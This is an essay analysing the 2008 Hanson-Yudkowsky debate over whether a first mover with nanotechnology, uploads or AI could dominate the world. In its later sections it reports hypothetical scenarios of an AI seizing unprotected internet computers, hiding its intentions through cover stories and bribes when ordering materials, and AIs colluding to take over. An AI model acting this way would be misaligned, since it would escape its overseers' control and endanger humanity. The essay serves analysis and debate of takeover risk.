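# Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination": could a first mover with nanotechnology win outright?

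## The 2008 debate and the technology it imagined

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published the essay *Total Nano Domination* on 27 November 2008. In it, he considered whether a group with a small lead in molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of making products by placing molecules with atomic precision, could take over the world. He thought that machines that copy themselves might well not be enough, but that a race becomes less stable as the technology takes over its own supply chain and the research that improves it.

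Yudkowsky wrote the essay in the middle of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Much of its vocabulary comes from posts the two had written over the previous two weeks about an imaginary company and a real computing laboratory.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In a 1981 paper, K. Eric Drexler proposed that chemists who learned to design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery that could hold reactive groups of atoms in exactly the right place. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) extended the idea to medicine, warfare and the economy. Popular culture turned it into a microscopic robot that snaps atoms together like bricks. Ventura (2026) says in *Engines of Creation at 40* that this image distorts the proposal. The machinery would work more like an enzyme, bringing two chosen molecules together at a chosen position and angle so that the reaction the designer wants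 happens and most others don't. Living cells already build things with molecular precision, so physics does not forbid such construction.

A nanofactory would be a machine that coordinates enormous numbers of these operations to make finished products from energy and prepared feedstock. In the version that matters for the debate, those products include more nanofactories. This is an extra assumption because, as Ventura points out, a factory need not reproduce itself, just as a semiconductor plant doesn't make semiconductor plants. A real system would also need measurement, waste handling and a way to deal with errors, and many objects would be unstable or prohibitively expensive to build molecule by molecule. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made much the same complaint, using a Boeing 747 as the example.

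The owner of an ordinary factory who wants to double output has to buy a second factory from someone else, but the owner of a nanofactory that copies itself only has to wait. Ten rounds of copying turn one machine into about a thousand, and thirty rounds turn it into about a billion, so the time per copy matters far more than the number of machines at the start. If a copy takes a day, a group that starts a week before its rivals has 128 machines when they have one, but if a copy takes a year, the same head start gives it almost no advantage. Another commenter was more than 90% confident that the first machine of this kind would copy itself only under carefully controlled conditions, which would make its owner depend on whoever maintains those conditions.

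No one has built a nanofactory, and Ventura still describes it as a long-term goal. Laboratories can move atoms a few at a time. The most direct work comes from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which hopes to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing; its parent company launched a $220-million project in 2019, as Henderson reported in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019). CBN's researchers inverted the usual microscope arrangement so that upright molecules on a surface both image a flat silicon probe and react with it. With this method Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, pulled single hydrogen atoms off the probe in 27 of 28 trials. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by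 inverted-mode STM*, then added carbon two atoms at a time, at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and drew an X out of eighteen atoms. In a separate sequence of four kinds of step, between 84% and 97% of attempts succeeded. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, removed about ten silicon atoms in a row and described the technique as a prerequisite for "eventual" products. "Eventual" seems the right word, because at a 93% success rate per step, a hundred placements in a row would succeed less than once in a thousand tries, and each transfer of carbon uses up a tool molecule that chemists must make beforehand. Other researchers are working with proteins, an approach closer to Drexler's 1981 proposal. In *Universal Fabricators*, a £50m programme run by ARIA, the British government's research agency, eleven teams are trying to use proteins as tools for assembling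 inorganic and composite materials. None of these projects has produced a machine that copies itself.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on the blog Overcoming Bias was mainly about whether an artificial intelligence could improve its own abilities so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called going "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They discussed nanotechnology as an easier case to think about. In a comment under *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky called it "simpler and less worrisome" than AI and suggested that if their real disagreement already showed up in the nanotechnology case, they should settle it there.

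Hanson had opened on 12 November with a puzzle about tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes these tools form a circle, in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while, an episode Hanson called a storm. Most storms fade, and he counted no more than three in human history that were large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

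Hanson then asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists reviewing a business plan. A firm called UberTool has found a promising set of tools that help improve one another, and it wants to spend millions pushing them through a storm of mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It doesn't plan to emerge until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. With a prize that large, even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, but Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the firm had even that chance.

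Yudkowsky replied that the firm would need an advance comparable to animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would not act that way.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and he spent years leading a skilled team that built them. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson granted that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. But Engelbart had grasped the importance of the century's most powerful invention before almost anyone else,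 he knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and his team was using its tools to make better ones. If a head start could ever let a small group displace everybody else, as farmers displaced hunters, Engelbart's looked like a good candidate.

Nothing like that happened. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some key idea, or that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of toolmakers and users, and that a small team can't supply them by itself. Hanson asked why, if the UberTool story is not reasonable, anyone should find it reasonable that a small team of AIs would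 improve itself until it took over the world.

One laboratory's disappointing results are weak evidence for a general rule about tools. They are also an awkward test of UberTool, because Engelbart demonstrated his inventions publicly and UberTool would hide its own. But Yudkowsky accepted that Engelbart would have failed with a secretive strategy too, and looked for a different reason.

The beginnings of that reason appear in the comments under Hanson's post of 16 November, which listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap grows, for instance, when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins make the next win easier, and it shrinks when information leaks. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry had much less lopsided results, mainly, he thought,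 because information leaked more. Yudkowsky agreed with these factors and added more, among them "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output comes back to it as a resource or as a change in its design. He focused mostly on recursivity and on how advantages accumulate, and thought that they explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term "recursivity".

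### The cascade factor

A clearer version came on 24 November, in a story about a nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team was stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that cause another to split. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. With layer fifty-seven in place, the team drew out the last control rod a little at a time, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. After the final twelve inches, *k* was 1.0006 and the radiation kept climbing, doubling every two minutes.

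Arithmetic shows why the fourth decimal place could matter so much. If each event causes *k* further events on average, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … When *k* is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and about 1,667 when *k* is 0.9994. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. With a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction doubles roughly every 1,155 rounds.

If improvements take the place of splitting atoms, *k* becomes the cascade factor, which is how much further improvement each improvement yields. With a *k* of 0.5, a 10% gain eventually grows to about 20%. With a *k* above 1, the gains continue until something outside the process stops them.

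Yudkowsky knew that the comparison was loose. Splitting uranium atoms are much alike, but discoveries all differ and have no common unit, and nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. For technology, *k* is therefore a way to frame a question, and Yudkowsky's values for it are judgements, not measurements. He also wrote that economists left the origin of discoveries to other fields, but he retracted this after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to research on the subject. Hanson added that insights probably follow something like a power law, with a few that help on a wide range of problems and many that help on only a narrow one. If so, a group with one brilliant idea still lacks most of what it needs, as Hanson had said about Engelbart.

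Two days later Yudkowsky returned to Engelbart and argued that Engelbart's *k* had been far below 1. Part of the problem was that the tools helped with so little of a person's thinking. Cutting and pasting text on a screen is better than retyping a page, but most of the work of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that no word processor can rewrite. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would turn out to be 2%. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When run on its own code, it may become 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't make it better at finding the next improvement.

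Engelbart's group also depended on hardware and software developed by thousands and eventually millions of other engineers, and its private tools did nothing to speed up their work. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.01 × 50%, or 0.5%. It is as if only 1% of the uranium in the pile could take part in the chain reaction. Other factors easily outweigh a gain that small. He noted that companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their own scientists that reduce their potential by more than 10%. Whether a firm in this position keeps its small advantage secret or sells it to everyone, it won't get far ahead of the world.

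Yudkowsky used the 1% as an illustration and offered no evidence that it was the right figure for Engelbart, but the structure of the argument doesn't depend on it. A group that made half of the progress it used would gain 25% from the same improvement, and a group that made all of it would gain the full 50%.

By this point the two men agreed about what had happened with Engelbart, and roughly agreed that it happened because his team relied on other people for too much of what it needed. Hanson thought this dependence was normal for tools, but Yudkowsky thought some technologies might escape it if they could "swallow" enough of the processes that drive their own improvement. His essay the next day considered molecular nanotechnology as a candidate, because a nanofactory might supply many of its own parts and much of its own energy.

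He had also allowed for a tool that was itself a mind and could take over more and more of outsiders' intellectual work. The debate already included one such mind, the upload, which Hanson called an "em". An em is a person's brain emulated on a computer, and it can work and, on good enough hardware, run faster than a biological brain. Hanson imagined large numbers of ems working for wages and renting their hardware. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, objected that each more productive type of em would price older ones out of their hardware, which would kill them, and that they were unlikely to accept this without resisting. If their owners had enough control to make whole lineages submit, Shulman argued, somebody could also use an obedient population of ems to set up a global singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" means a world order with a single decision-making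 agency at the highest level. That agency could be a dictator or an elected world government, as long as it has no rival at the same level.

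## Yudkowsky's argument: why small leads could become decisive

By 2008 engineers had been using computers to design better computers for decades, yet no company or country had turned an early lead in computing into control of the world. Yudkowsky began *Total Nano Domination* with this observation and asked whether nanotechnology would follow the same pattern. Its development might spread smoothly across many countries. One country might gain a large, perhaps temporary advantage at great expense, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Or a small group might gain a slight lead, compound it and outpace everyone else.

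### Growth outside the world economy

Yudkowsky worried more about a small group with a nanofactory than a small group with a better car factory, because the nanofactory's owner might have little need to buy anything. A car maker buys machined components from many suppliers. A nanofactory's components are atoms, which are identical, perfectly made, and already all around it. If it can build solar cells, it can also supply its own energy.

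This matters because, as in Engelbart's case, a group's improvements compound only through the work it does itself. Suppose the owner of a nanofactory finds a way to build solar cells in half the time. The extra energy goes into more nanofactories, which build more solar cells, and the gain continues without outside help. Yudkowsky didn't think owning the supply chain would always be enough. He doubted that Engelbart could have taken off even with a private chip plant and power station, because computers did too little to speed up making more computers.

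He also granted that nanotechnology had so far developed just as computing had. Each laboratory bought its equipment and power from outside, learned most of what it knew from other laboratories, and worked on a small piece of the problem. A machine that copies itself would be a very advanced product. People may underestimate how hard self-copying is because every living thing does it, but Yudkowsky argued that living things do it because evolution tends to build it into everything, whether or not it is easy. Still, he thought it would be silly to consider the matter settled.

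### Freitas's two-day calculation

Suppose that a hundred groups are trying to build replicators and one succeeds a week before the rest. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days, on assumptions that Yudkowsky considered highly conservative. If so, a week looks long enough for the first group's replicators to spread before any other group succeeds.

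The calculation comes from Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means the consumption of the living environment. The two days are how long one "aerovore" would need to multiply until its descendants blocked all sunlight. An aerovore is a solar-powered replicator with a radius of 275 nanometres that floats in the air and builds copies of itself from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen there, rather than from living things. Freitas thought it would be very difficult to make a replicator from those four elements alone, though possible in theory.

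That would take about 2 × 10²⁷ aerovores, enough for their combined cross-section to equal the surface area of the Earth. Freitas calculated the time as

*t* = τ ln(4*R*² / *r*²),

where *R* is the radius of the Earth, *r* is the radius of an aerovore and τ is 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes. The logarithm comes to about 63, so the answer is 63 × 2,750 seconds, or 2.0 days.

Freitas used a natural logarithm, so τ in his equation is the time the population takes to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. With τ at 2,750 seconds, the population doubles every 32 minutes. The programmer Hal Finney called τ a "reproduction time" when summarising the scenario for a mailing list (Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*), which most readers would take to mean that the population doubles every 2,750 seconds. Doubling every 32 minutes requires each part of a half-built machine to start working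 as soon as it is finished, and Freitas wrote that it would usually be more practical to finish a machine before using it. If the population doubles only every 2,750 seconds, the 91 doublings it needs take 2.9 days.

Either answer is well under a week. The calculation has a more serious problem, which is that it ignores aerovores' travel time. Freitas estimated that at a typical wind speed of 10 metres per second, replicators from a single site would need at least 30 days to cover the globe. The minimum falls to three days with a hundred evenly spaced sites and to six hours with ten thousand. A group with a week's lead would therefore have to send its first machines all over the world. The two-day figure isn't conservative, at least about growth and travel.

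Freitas also wrote about how to stop such machines. Instruments of the time could detect a 1% loss of sunlight, which would come about three and a half hours before total darkness. Sensitive enough dust monitors might detect the aerovores at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which would extend the warning to about 14 hours. A million sites around the world would then each release 88 kilograms of tiny robots carrying pieces of mesh, and the robots would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. Finney was not reassured, because the defenders would also have to clear the lungs of every animal, and start again if they missed any.

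Defence is also harder in Yudkowsky's race, because it requires 88,000 tonnes of advanced robots in advance and the leader's rivals are still a week away from their first replicator. But the leader would gain little by using aerovores, which would darken its own sky too. Freitas's estimate of how quickly someone could ruin the Earth's surface is weak evidence about how quickly someone could take control of it.

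### Why a week might not be enough

Yudkowsky raised this problem himself. He wrote that to govern the world, a group would need fusion weapons, "surveillance bacteria" or some other way to enforce its will, and that somebody would have to design these and make them work. A week might be nowhere near enough for that unless others had already published tested designs that a replicator could build.

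Cheap manufacturing wouldn't remove this work. Programmers control every bit in a computer, and it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want. Yudkowsky thought the assumptions in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* were suitably cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. The difficulty of design was the main reason Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, without giving any state or company a sudden advantage.

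He also pointed out that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. Suppose such a machine can copy itself every day and its owner can buy a thousand chips a day. The number of machines doubles daily for ten days, to about a thousand, then grows by only a thousand a day. After thirty days the owner has about 21,000 machines, whereas a machine that made its own chips would have multiplied to about a billion. The owner's growth would also stop if the supplier stopped selling chips.

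With 25 countries racing and sharing some of their results, Yudkowsky doubted that a single country would suddenly achieve self-replication. By the time one country had machines that copied themselves from materials in the environment, many others would have machines that needed prepared feedstock. All of them would still have their old weapons, and nuclear missiles would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology.

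The chip example also weakens this reassurance, because it shows that the last step could still be abrupt. Going from 90% to 99% makes each machine cheaper, but steady growth becomes doubling only at 100%. How much that matters depends on how far behind the others are and how many machines they already have.

Yudkowsky didn't fully trust his reassuring story either. It depended on many details, any of which could be wrong, and it left out how people would behave before the machines arrived. If American intelligence expected Russia to have self-replicating nanotechnology within a year, and Russia expected the same of the United States, he couldn't say what would happen to nuclear deterrence. He added that the Victorians might have felt the same about nuclear weapons, which the world economy has survived.

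### The upload race

He then supposed that the world gets through all of this. Full-scale nanotechnology exists, countries trade designs, and nobody does more than a fraction of the world's engineering. Several states are now racing to produce reliable uploads, and one succeeds in making uploads that can do research, a day ahead of the others. Its rivals' uploads suffer seizures and memory faults and can't contribute.

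Yudkowsky guessed that if nanotechnology were already available, the first working uploads might run at 10,000 times human speed. He estimated in a comment that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity could run enough uploads to outnumber a group of biological researchers. In their first hour, which they would experience as more than a year, the uploads might repair some of their own faults and reach 100,000 times human speed. The next hour would give them about eleven more years, in which they might reach a million times human speed and start working on making themselves more intelligent.

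| Speed compared with a human | Thinking time in 50 minutes | Thinking time in an hour | Thinking time in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 30 seconds | 36 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 10,000 times | 0.95 years | 1.1 years | 27 years |
| 100,000 times | 9.5 years | 11 years | 274 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 95 years | 114 years | 2,740 years |

The leading state could publish its methods and let the others catch up, but it would have to trust that none of them was hiding a trick for running uploads ten times faster still. If one of them was, that advantage could be decisive within a day.

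The first row of the table shows why the order of inventions matters. If uploads arrive before nanotechnology, when computers can run them at only a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead provides 14 minutes of thought. Everyone then has working uploads by the time the fast hardware appears. The danger comes from what people in this debate call a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers already exist when somebody learns how to use them. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, in which even slow uploads found a way to increase their intelligence very rapidly.

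The table accounts only for thinking, but research also involves waiting for experiments. One commenter asked whether fast uploads would get results from the Large Hadron Collider any sooner. If a tenth of a project's time goes on experiments that can't be hurried, even infinitely fast thinkers can finish it only ten times faster, and a day's lead is worth ten days instead of 27 years. Improving uploads might involve fewer slow experiments than particle physics, since much of the work would be on software. But Yudkowsky's scenario depends heavily on how much waiting would remain, and he gave no estimate of it.

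### Technologies that swallow their own supply chains

Yudkowsky used nanotechnology only to illustrate the broader claim that races between optimizers become less stable as the optimizers become more "self-swallowing". He used "optimizer" to mean anything that searches for better designs or plans, such as a person, a company or an AI. An optimizer becomes more self-swallowing as it takes over the processes that produce and improve it.

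He illustrated this with a thought experiment about sending machines back in time. He guessed that the Soviet Union couldn't have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, if it came with plenty of software but no record of later history or science. The computer industry is powerful, but it depends on chip factories that didn't exist in 1950. A nanofactory with a library of designs for fusion generators and surveillance bacteria might be enough, because it could build all the factories its owner needed. If the owner failed, it would be because they were too slow to develop and use new designs. With an upload running inside the nanofactory, research would no longer depend on outsiders either, and he wrote that the world "might end in five minutes or so".

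The comparison slightly favors the nanofactory over the computer, because the nanofactory comes with a library of working designs, which the group with a week's lead lacked. Yudkowsky said he didn't expect nanotechnology to appear with such a library, and that he only wanted to show how concentrated the power would be.

His other example is news of a battery that is 50% better. Today such news usually comes to nothing, because someone would have to build a new factory to make the battery. In a world of nanofactories, a defence minister might have five minutes after hearing the news before every rival weapon contained the new battery. If the 50% improvement is in the speed of uploads, it also speeds up the search for the next improvement. When uploads already run at 10,000 times human speed, a state that gets the improvement 50 minutes before anyone else gains nearly half a year of extra research.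 If its uploads use that time to find two more improvements of the same size, they will be running at about 3.4 times their rivals' speed.

Yudkowsky argued that such a world would need stronger forces holding it together than ours does, but he didn't claim that it must end with one winner. If everyone traded every advance, they would stay level, and if most of a group's research came from outside, a private gain of 50% would lead to little further gain. He also didn't believe the scenario, and called the whole upload future a wrong turn. He expected that somebody would instead use nanocomputers to create an AI by brute force, without making it care about people, and that the world would end soon afterwards.

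### The same argument applied to AI

Yudkowsky used nanotechnology as a practice case for thinking about AI. In the week after the essay, he argued that AI would have stronger feedback, larger gaps between projects and more obstacles to sharing than nanotechnology would.

Yudkowsky explained feedback with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings rise in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on how much has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. People have reinvested their discoveries in farming, science and computers, but have never used them to redesign the circuits of their own brains. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could start using it at once, and would then look for the next improvement with a better mind. He expected this process either to fizzle out or to explode, because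 steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

He conceded that nobody could solve such equations for a real AI. He argued that returns can't have diminished steeply on the way to human intelligence, because evolution produced the human brain without a dramatic increase in effort, and a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. When Hanson asked whether anyone had published this result, Yudkowsky didn't know of anyone who had. Even if he was right about evolution, that is weak evidence of how well an AI would redesign itself beyond the human level.

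An AI might also suddenly gain a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky imagined one that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly protected computers across the internet, which gives it ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and each later one can use far more hardware. He thought the gaps between projects would be larger because AI depends more on insight, and one project may have an insight that the others lack.

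Such a gap lasts only if the others can't copy what the leader learns. Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find copying hard, even if they wanted to help each other. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it, and what they later learn about apples will in effect be in different languages. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble. In 2008, developers could buy data for a new program, but they didn't buy what another program had already learned, and very few algorithms came into general use. An AI could therefore change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. He accepted that AIs with the same design might share more, and that superintelligent ones might overcome the problem entirely.

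Sharing among AIs might not help humans much. Nobody can install a new algorithm in a biological brain, so a population of AIs could trade improvements, stay level with one another and leave people behind. Yudkowsky thought that the AIs might then reach a compromise and take over together. The obstacles to sharing affect whether one AI wins or many do, but humans could lose in either case.

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, comparing two kinds of competition. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because a country that is behind can easily import what others already know. Chimpanzees could not import the genes that were improving human brains, so they fell further behind. If AI projects are like chimpanzees and humans, a lead of seven days might grow until the first AI could shut down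 or restrict all its competitors and become a singleton.

By then he had moved somewhat closer to Hanson's view. Programmers had made faster progress on chess programs by publishing their code, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would become more alike, which would make sharing easier. Yudkowsky now described a world of many AIs trading with one another as "not completely unthinkable". He still expected one AI to pull ahead, mainly because he expected very large returns on self-improvement. He wrote that if a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds, the runner-up would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. He admitted that he didn't find this example plausible himself, and left the size of the returns as an open problem.

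## Hanson's replies: trade, local production and self-fulfilling war

Hanson first responded to *Total Nano Domination* by asking whether "full-scale nanotech" meant that a group could make everything it needed on one site, with fully automated machines and little loss of efficiency. He also asked whether those machines could double in much less than a day, so that the first team with working uploads would soon run more uploads than all the other teams together. Yudkowsky answered that the upload race depended on how many nanocomputers already existed, not on production as such. But self-sufficient production was very important to the rest of his essay, and Hanson spent much of the following week explaining why he doubted it.

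### The appeal of self-sufficiency

The same day, Hanson posted extracts from his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*. He thought futurists expect far too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. People evolved in small tribes that made most of what they used, and they still underrate how much they depend on strangers. Shipping goods around the world lets each place specialise, and specialists who work near one another are much better at improving their specialty. Hanson thought this gain vastly outweighed the cost of transport.

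One of Hanson's examples was the self-sufficient space colony. He pointed out that such a colony would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica, yet hardly anyone wants to build one there. Another example was Drexler's nanofactory, which would have to do the work of a whole manufacturing economy inside one device, including quality control and error recovery. Hanson thought this would take far better artificial intelligence than anyone had.

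He also included foom, though not yet under that name, and argued that it depends on two assumptions. The first is that progress in some area of technology requires only advances in that same area, which a small group can keep making by itself. The second is that progress in that area alone is enough to let the group take over. Hanson expected groups that trade to stay well ahead of isolated groups, though both become more capable over time.

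The Antarctic example doesn't prove much. People there import their supplies because importing is cheaper than making everything on the ice, and Yudkowsky was imagining a machine that might make local production cheaper. Hanson's point about relative growth is harder to answer. Suppose that nanofactory owners who trade designs can double their output every ten days, while an owner who works in secret needs twelve days. After 120 days the traders' output has grown 4,096-fold and the secretive owner's has grown 1,024-fold, a quarter as much.

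Hanson had made similar arguments for years. In a mailing-list message, *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, he accepted that nanotechnology would help people make better nanotechnology, but said this implied only change "at some speed". He thought people would still have to imagine, design, test and market very complicated machines. In another message, *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he said he found it hard to take a takeover by a small laboratory seriously. A correspondent suggested that a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory. Hanson thought this was fair and revised the essay.

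Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that the large gain from automating a factory comes when the last person leaves. Automating one step does little good while people still control the others, because the factory can't run at full speed or close its personnel department. He thought nanotechnology would make full automation easier, since designers would choose every part of the system, down to a scale where parts behave very regularly, and nobody would be walking around on the factory floor. It would also make automation necessary, because a nanofactory would perform too many operations for people to oversee, just as a computer chip would be impossible if someone had to watch each transistor.

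He didn't expect a fully automated system to appear all at once. He guessed that it would develop as DNA sequencing had, with each operator handling a larger system until, in some cases, no operators remained. Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase gradually, but denied that automated production had to be local. Each group might automate one stage and ship its output to the next.

Yudkowsky offered computers as a counterexample. Special-purpose chips can do many tasks faster than general ones, and sending data costs almost nothing, yet the typical computer did its work on its own processors. He admitted that this proved nothing. The example is also weaker now, because people send many of their hardest computing tasks to distant data centres full of specialised chips. Hanson replied at the time that manufacturing and computing were each reasonably well adapted to current conditions,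 and that nobody knew which way future conditions would push them.

### Where the factories would be

Hanson returned to the subject on 2 December in *Whither Manufacturing?* In the 1970s, he wrote, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because computing was cheaper on bigger machines. They had overlooked the cost of administering a shared machine, and people bought personal computers to avoid it. Hanson thought nanotechnology enthusiasts had drawn too broad a lesson from this. They pictured a fridge-sized appliance that would make almost anything from a few cartridges, as if all production had to become personal eventually.

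He saw no such law. Where people make things depends on costs that pull in different directions, and one of the strongest pulls towards big plants is a rough rule for processing bulk materials. The amount a plant can process grows with the volume of its equipment, but the cost of making and managing the equipment grows more like its surface area. If *Q* is throughput and *C* is the cost of the machinery, then

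*C* ∝ *Q*^(2/3).

Doubling the length, width and height of a tank multiplies its volume by eight and its surface by four. A plant with eight times the throughput therefore needs machinery that costs about four times as much, which halves the machinery cost per tonne. With a thousand times the throughput, that cost falls to a tenth.

Other factors favour small plants. They are closer to their customers, so they can deliver faster and more cheaply, and they can offer more variety and try out more methods. They can also avoid regulation more easily, though large plants can win more subsidies. Governments sometimes want local production to avoid depending on foreigners. Where patents and copyrights are weak, a firm may prefer to make and sell the parts itself rather than share the recipe.

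The two-thirds rule may not apply inside a nanofactory. A chemical plant can expand by using a bigger tank, but a nanofactory would probably increase its output by adding more tiny machines of the same kind, and twice as many machines would cost about twice as much. The rule fits feedstock purification better. Know-how seems a bigger obstacle. Hanson observed that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve the quality they do, and that they rely on expensive, intelligent workers because they can't automate their work. He wasn't sure manufacturing could be fully automated without full AI. If it can't, the first group to get a self-sufficient nanofactory would already have a human-level AI, and the nanotechnology race would largely be an AI race.

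Yudkowsky didn't object to most of this. He added that "nanoblocks" which rearranged themselves on demand could meet many needs, which would make production more local and design more global. Hanson then concluded that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for an AI to secretly build what it needs for a takeover. Yudkowsky thought an AI with good social skills could invent cover stories or pay bribes. Most laboratories already ordered proteins from outside suppliers, and he didn't think a smart AI's order would raise any alarm.

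Hanson suggested that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why it should, since ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are fairly general molecular factories and can replicate themselves. This overstates what ribosomes can do, because they need the rest of the cell for energy, materials and instructions. Hanson objected that a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into a tiny industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's scenario could still work in a world of specialised, scattered factories, but only if the AI were intelligent enough to do without them.

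### Total tech wars

Between these two posts, Hanson raised a different objection that would apply even if Yudkowsky were right about the machinery. Every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a contest. If one side believes its opponents want total victory, it may decide it must never cooperate with them and must put everything it has into growing and fighting. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson wrote that such a war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". It need not involve shooting. A group might grow quietly for years and convert its wealth into weapons only at the end.

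Big technologies encourage this kind of thinking because they make the outcome less certain, which frightens whoever is ahead and gives hope to whoever is behind. Suppose one country leads another by ten points on some scale of power, and a new technology shifts the gap by a random amount. If the shift has a standard deviation of five points, the country behind has about a 2% chance of overtaking. If the standard deviation is twenty points, the chance is about 31%. A large enough technological change can therefore threaten existing leaders as well as help them.

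Hanson thought uploads were the largest disruption that was more likely than not to happen. The change might be smooth if brain scanning and modelling were good enough well before computers were cheap enough, since uploads would then replace workers gradually as hardware prices fell. But he conceded that one group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly made the last modelling breakthrough when hardware already cost far less than human wages. If it also believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. This scenario is close to Yudkowsky's upload race, including the hardware overhang. Hanson denied that the winner had to behave like a conqueror, since most conflicts today take place within a system of peace and property, where winners rarely do others much harm by spending what they have won.

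Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalise a company about to make such a breakthrough. Hanson replied that governments have a poor record in technology races. He said they have wasted money on many projects that their region supposedly had to win, guess badly about which races they can win, and overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting somebody else dominate. Hanson listed no cases, so this is more an informed generalisation than a finding. It also doesn't contradict Shulman, because a government that overrates being first is more likely to seize the company.

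Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war", which he thought might provoke violence. He preferred "winner-take-all", which he said described the technology rather than anyone's attitude. He also pointed out that he had tried to reduce conflict over what an advanced AI should want. His proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, was roughly to have the AI work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He expected well-meaning projects to cooperate more readily on that goal than if one wanted a libertarian AI and another a social democratic one.

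He then described three forms that the "landscape" of technology might take. In a smooth landscape, nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate, even if groups keep their discoveries to themselves. In a steep one, a group that keeps its discoveries private can compound them and dominate the rest. Sharing prevents this, because even the leader then produces only a small part of the progress it uses. In a landscape with cliffs, sharing does not prevent domination. Even if the groups trade everything they know up to some date, the next discovery may give one of them the option of taking over. Or one group may leave the agreement and win with its own research, perhaps while still learning from what the others publish.

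| Landscape | If groups keep discoveries private | If groups share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | One group can dominate | Nobody dominates |
| Cliffs | One group can dominate | One group can still dominate |

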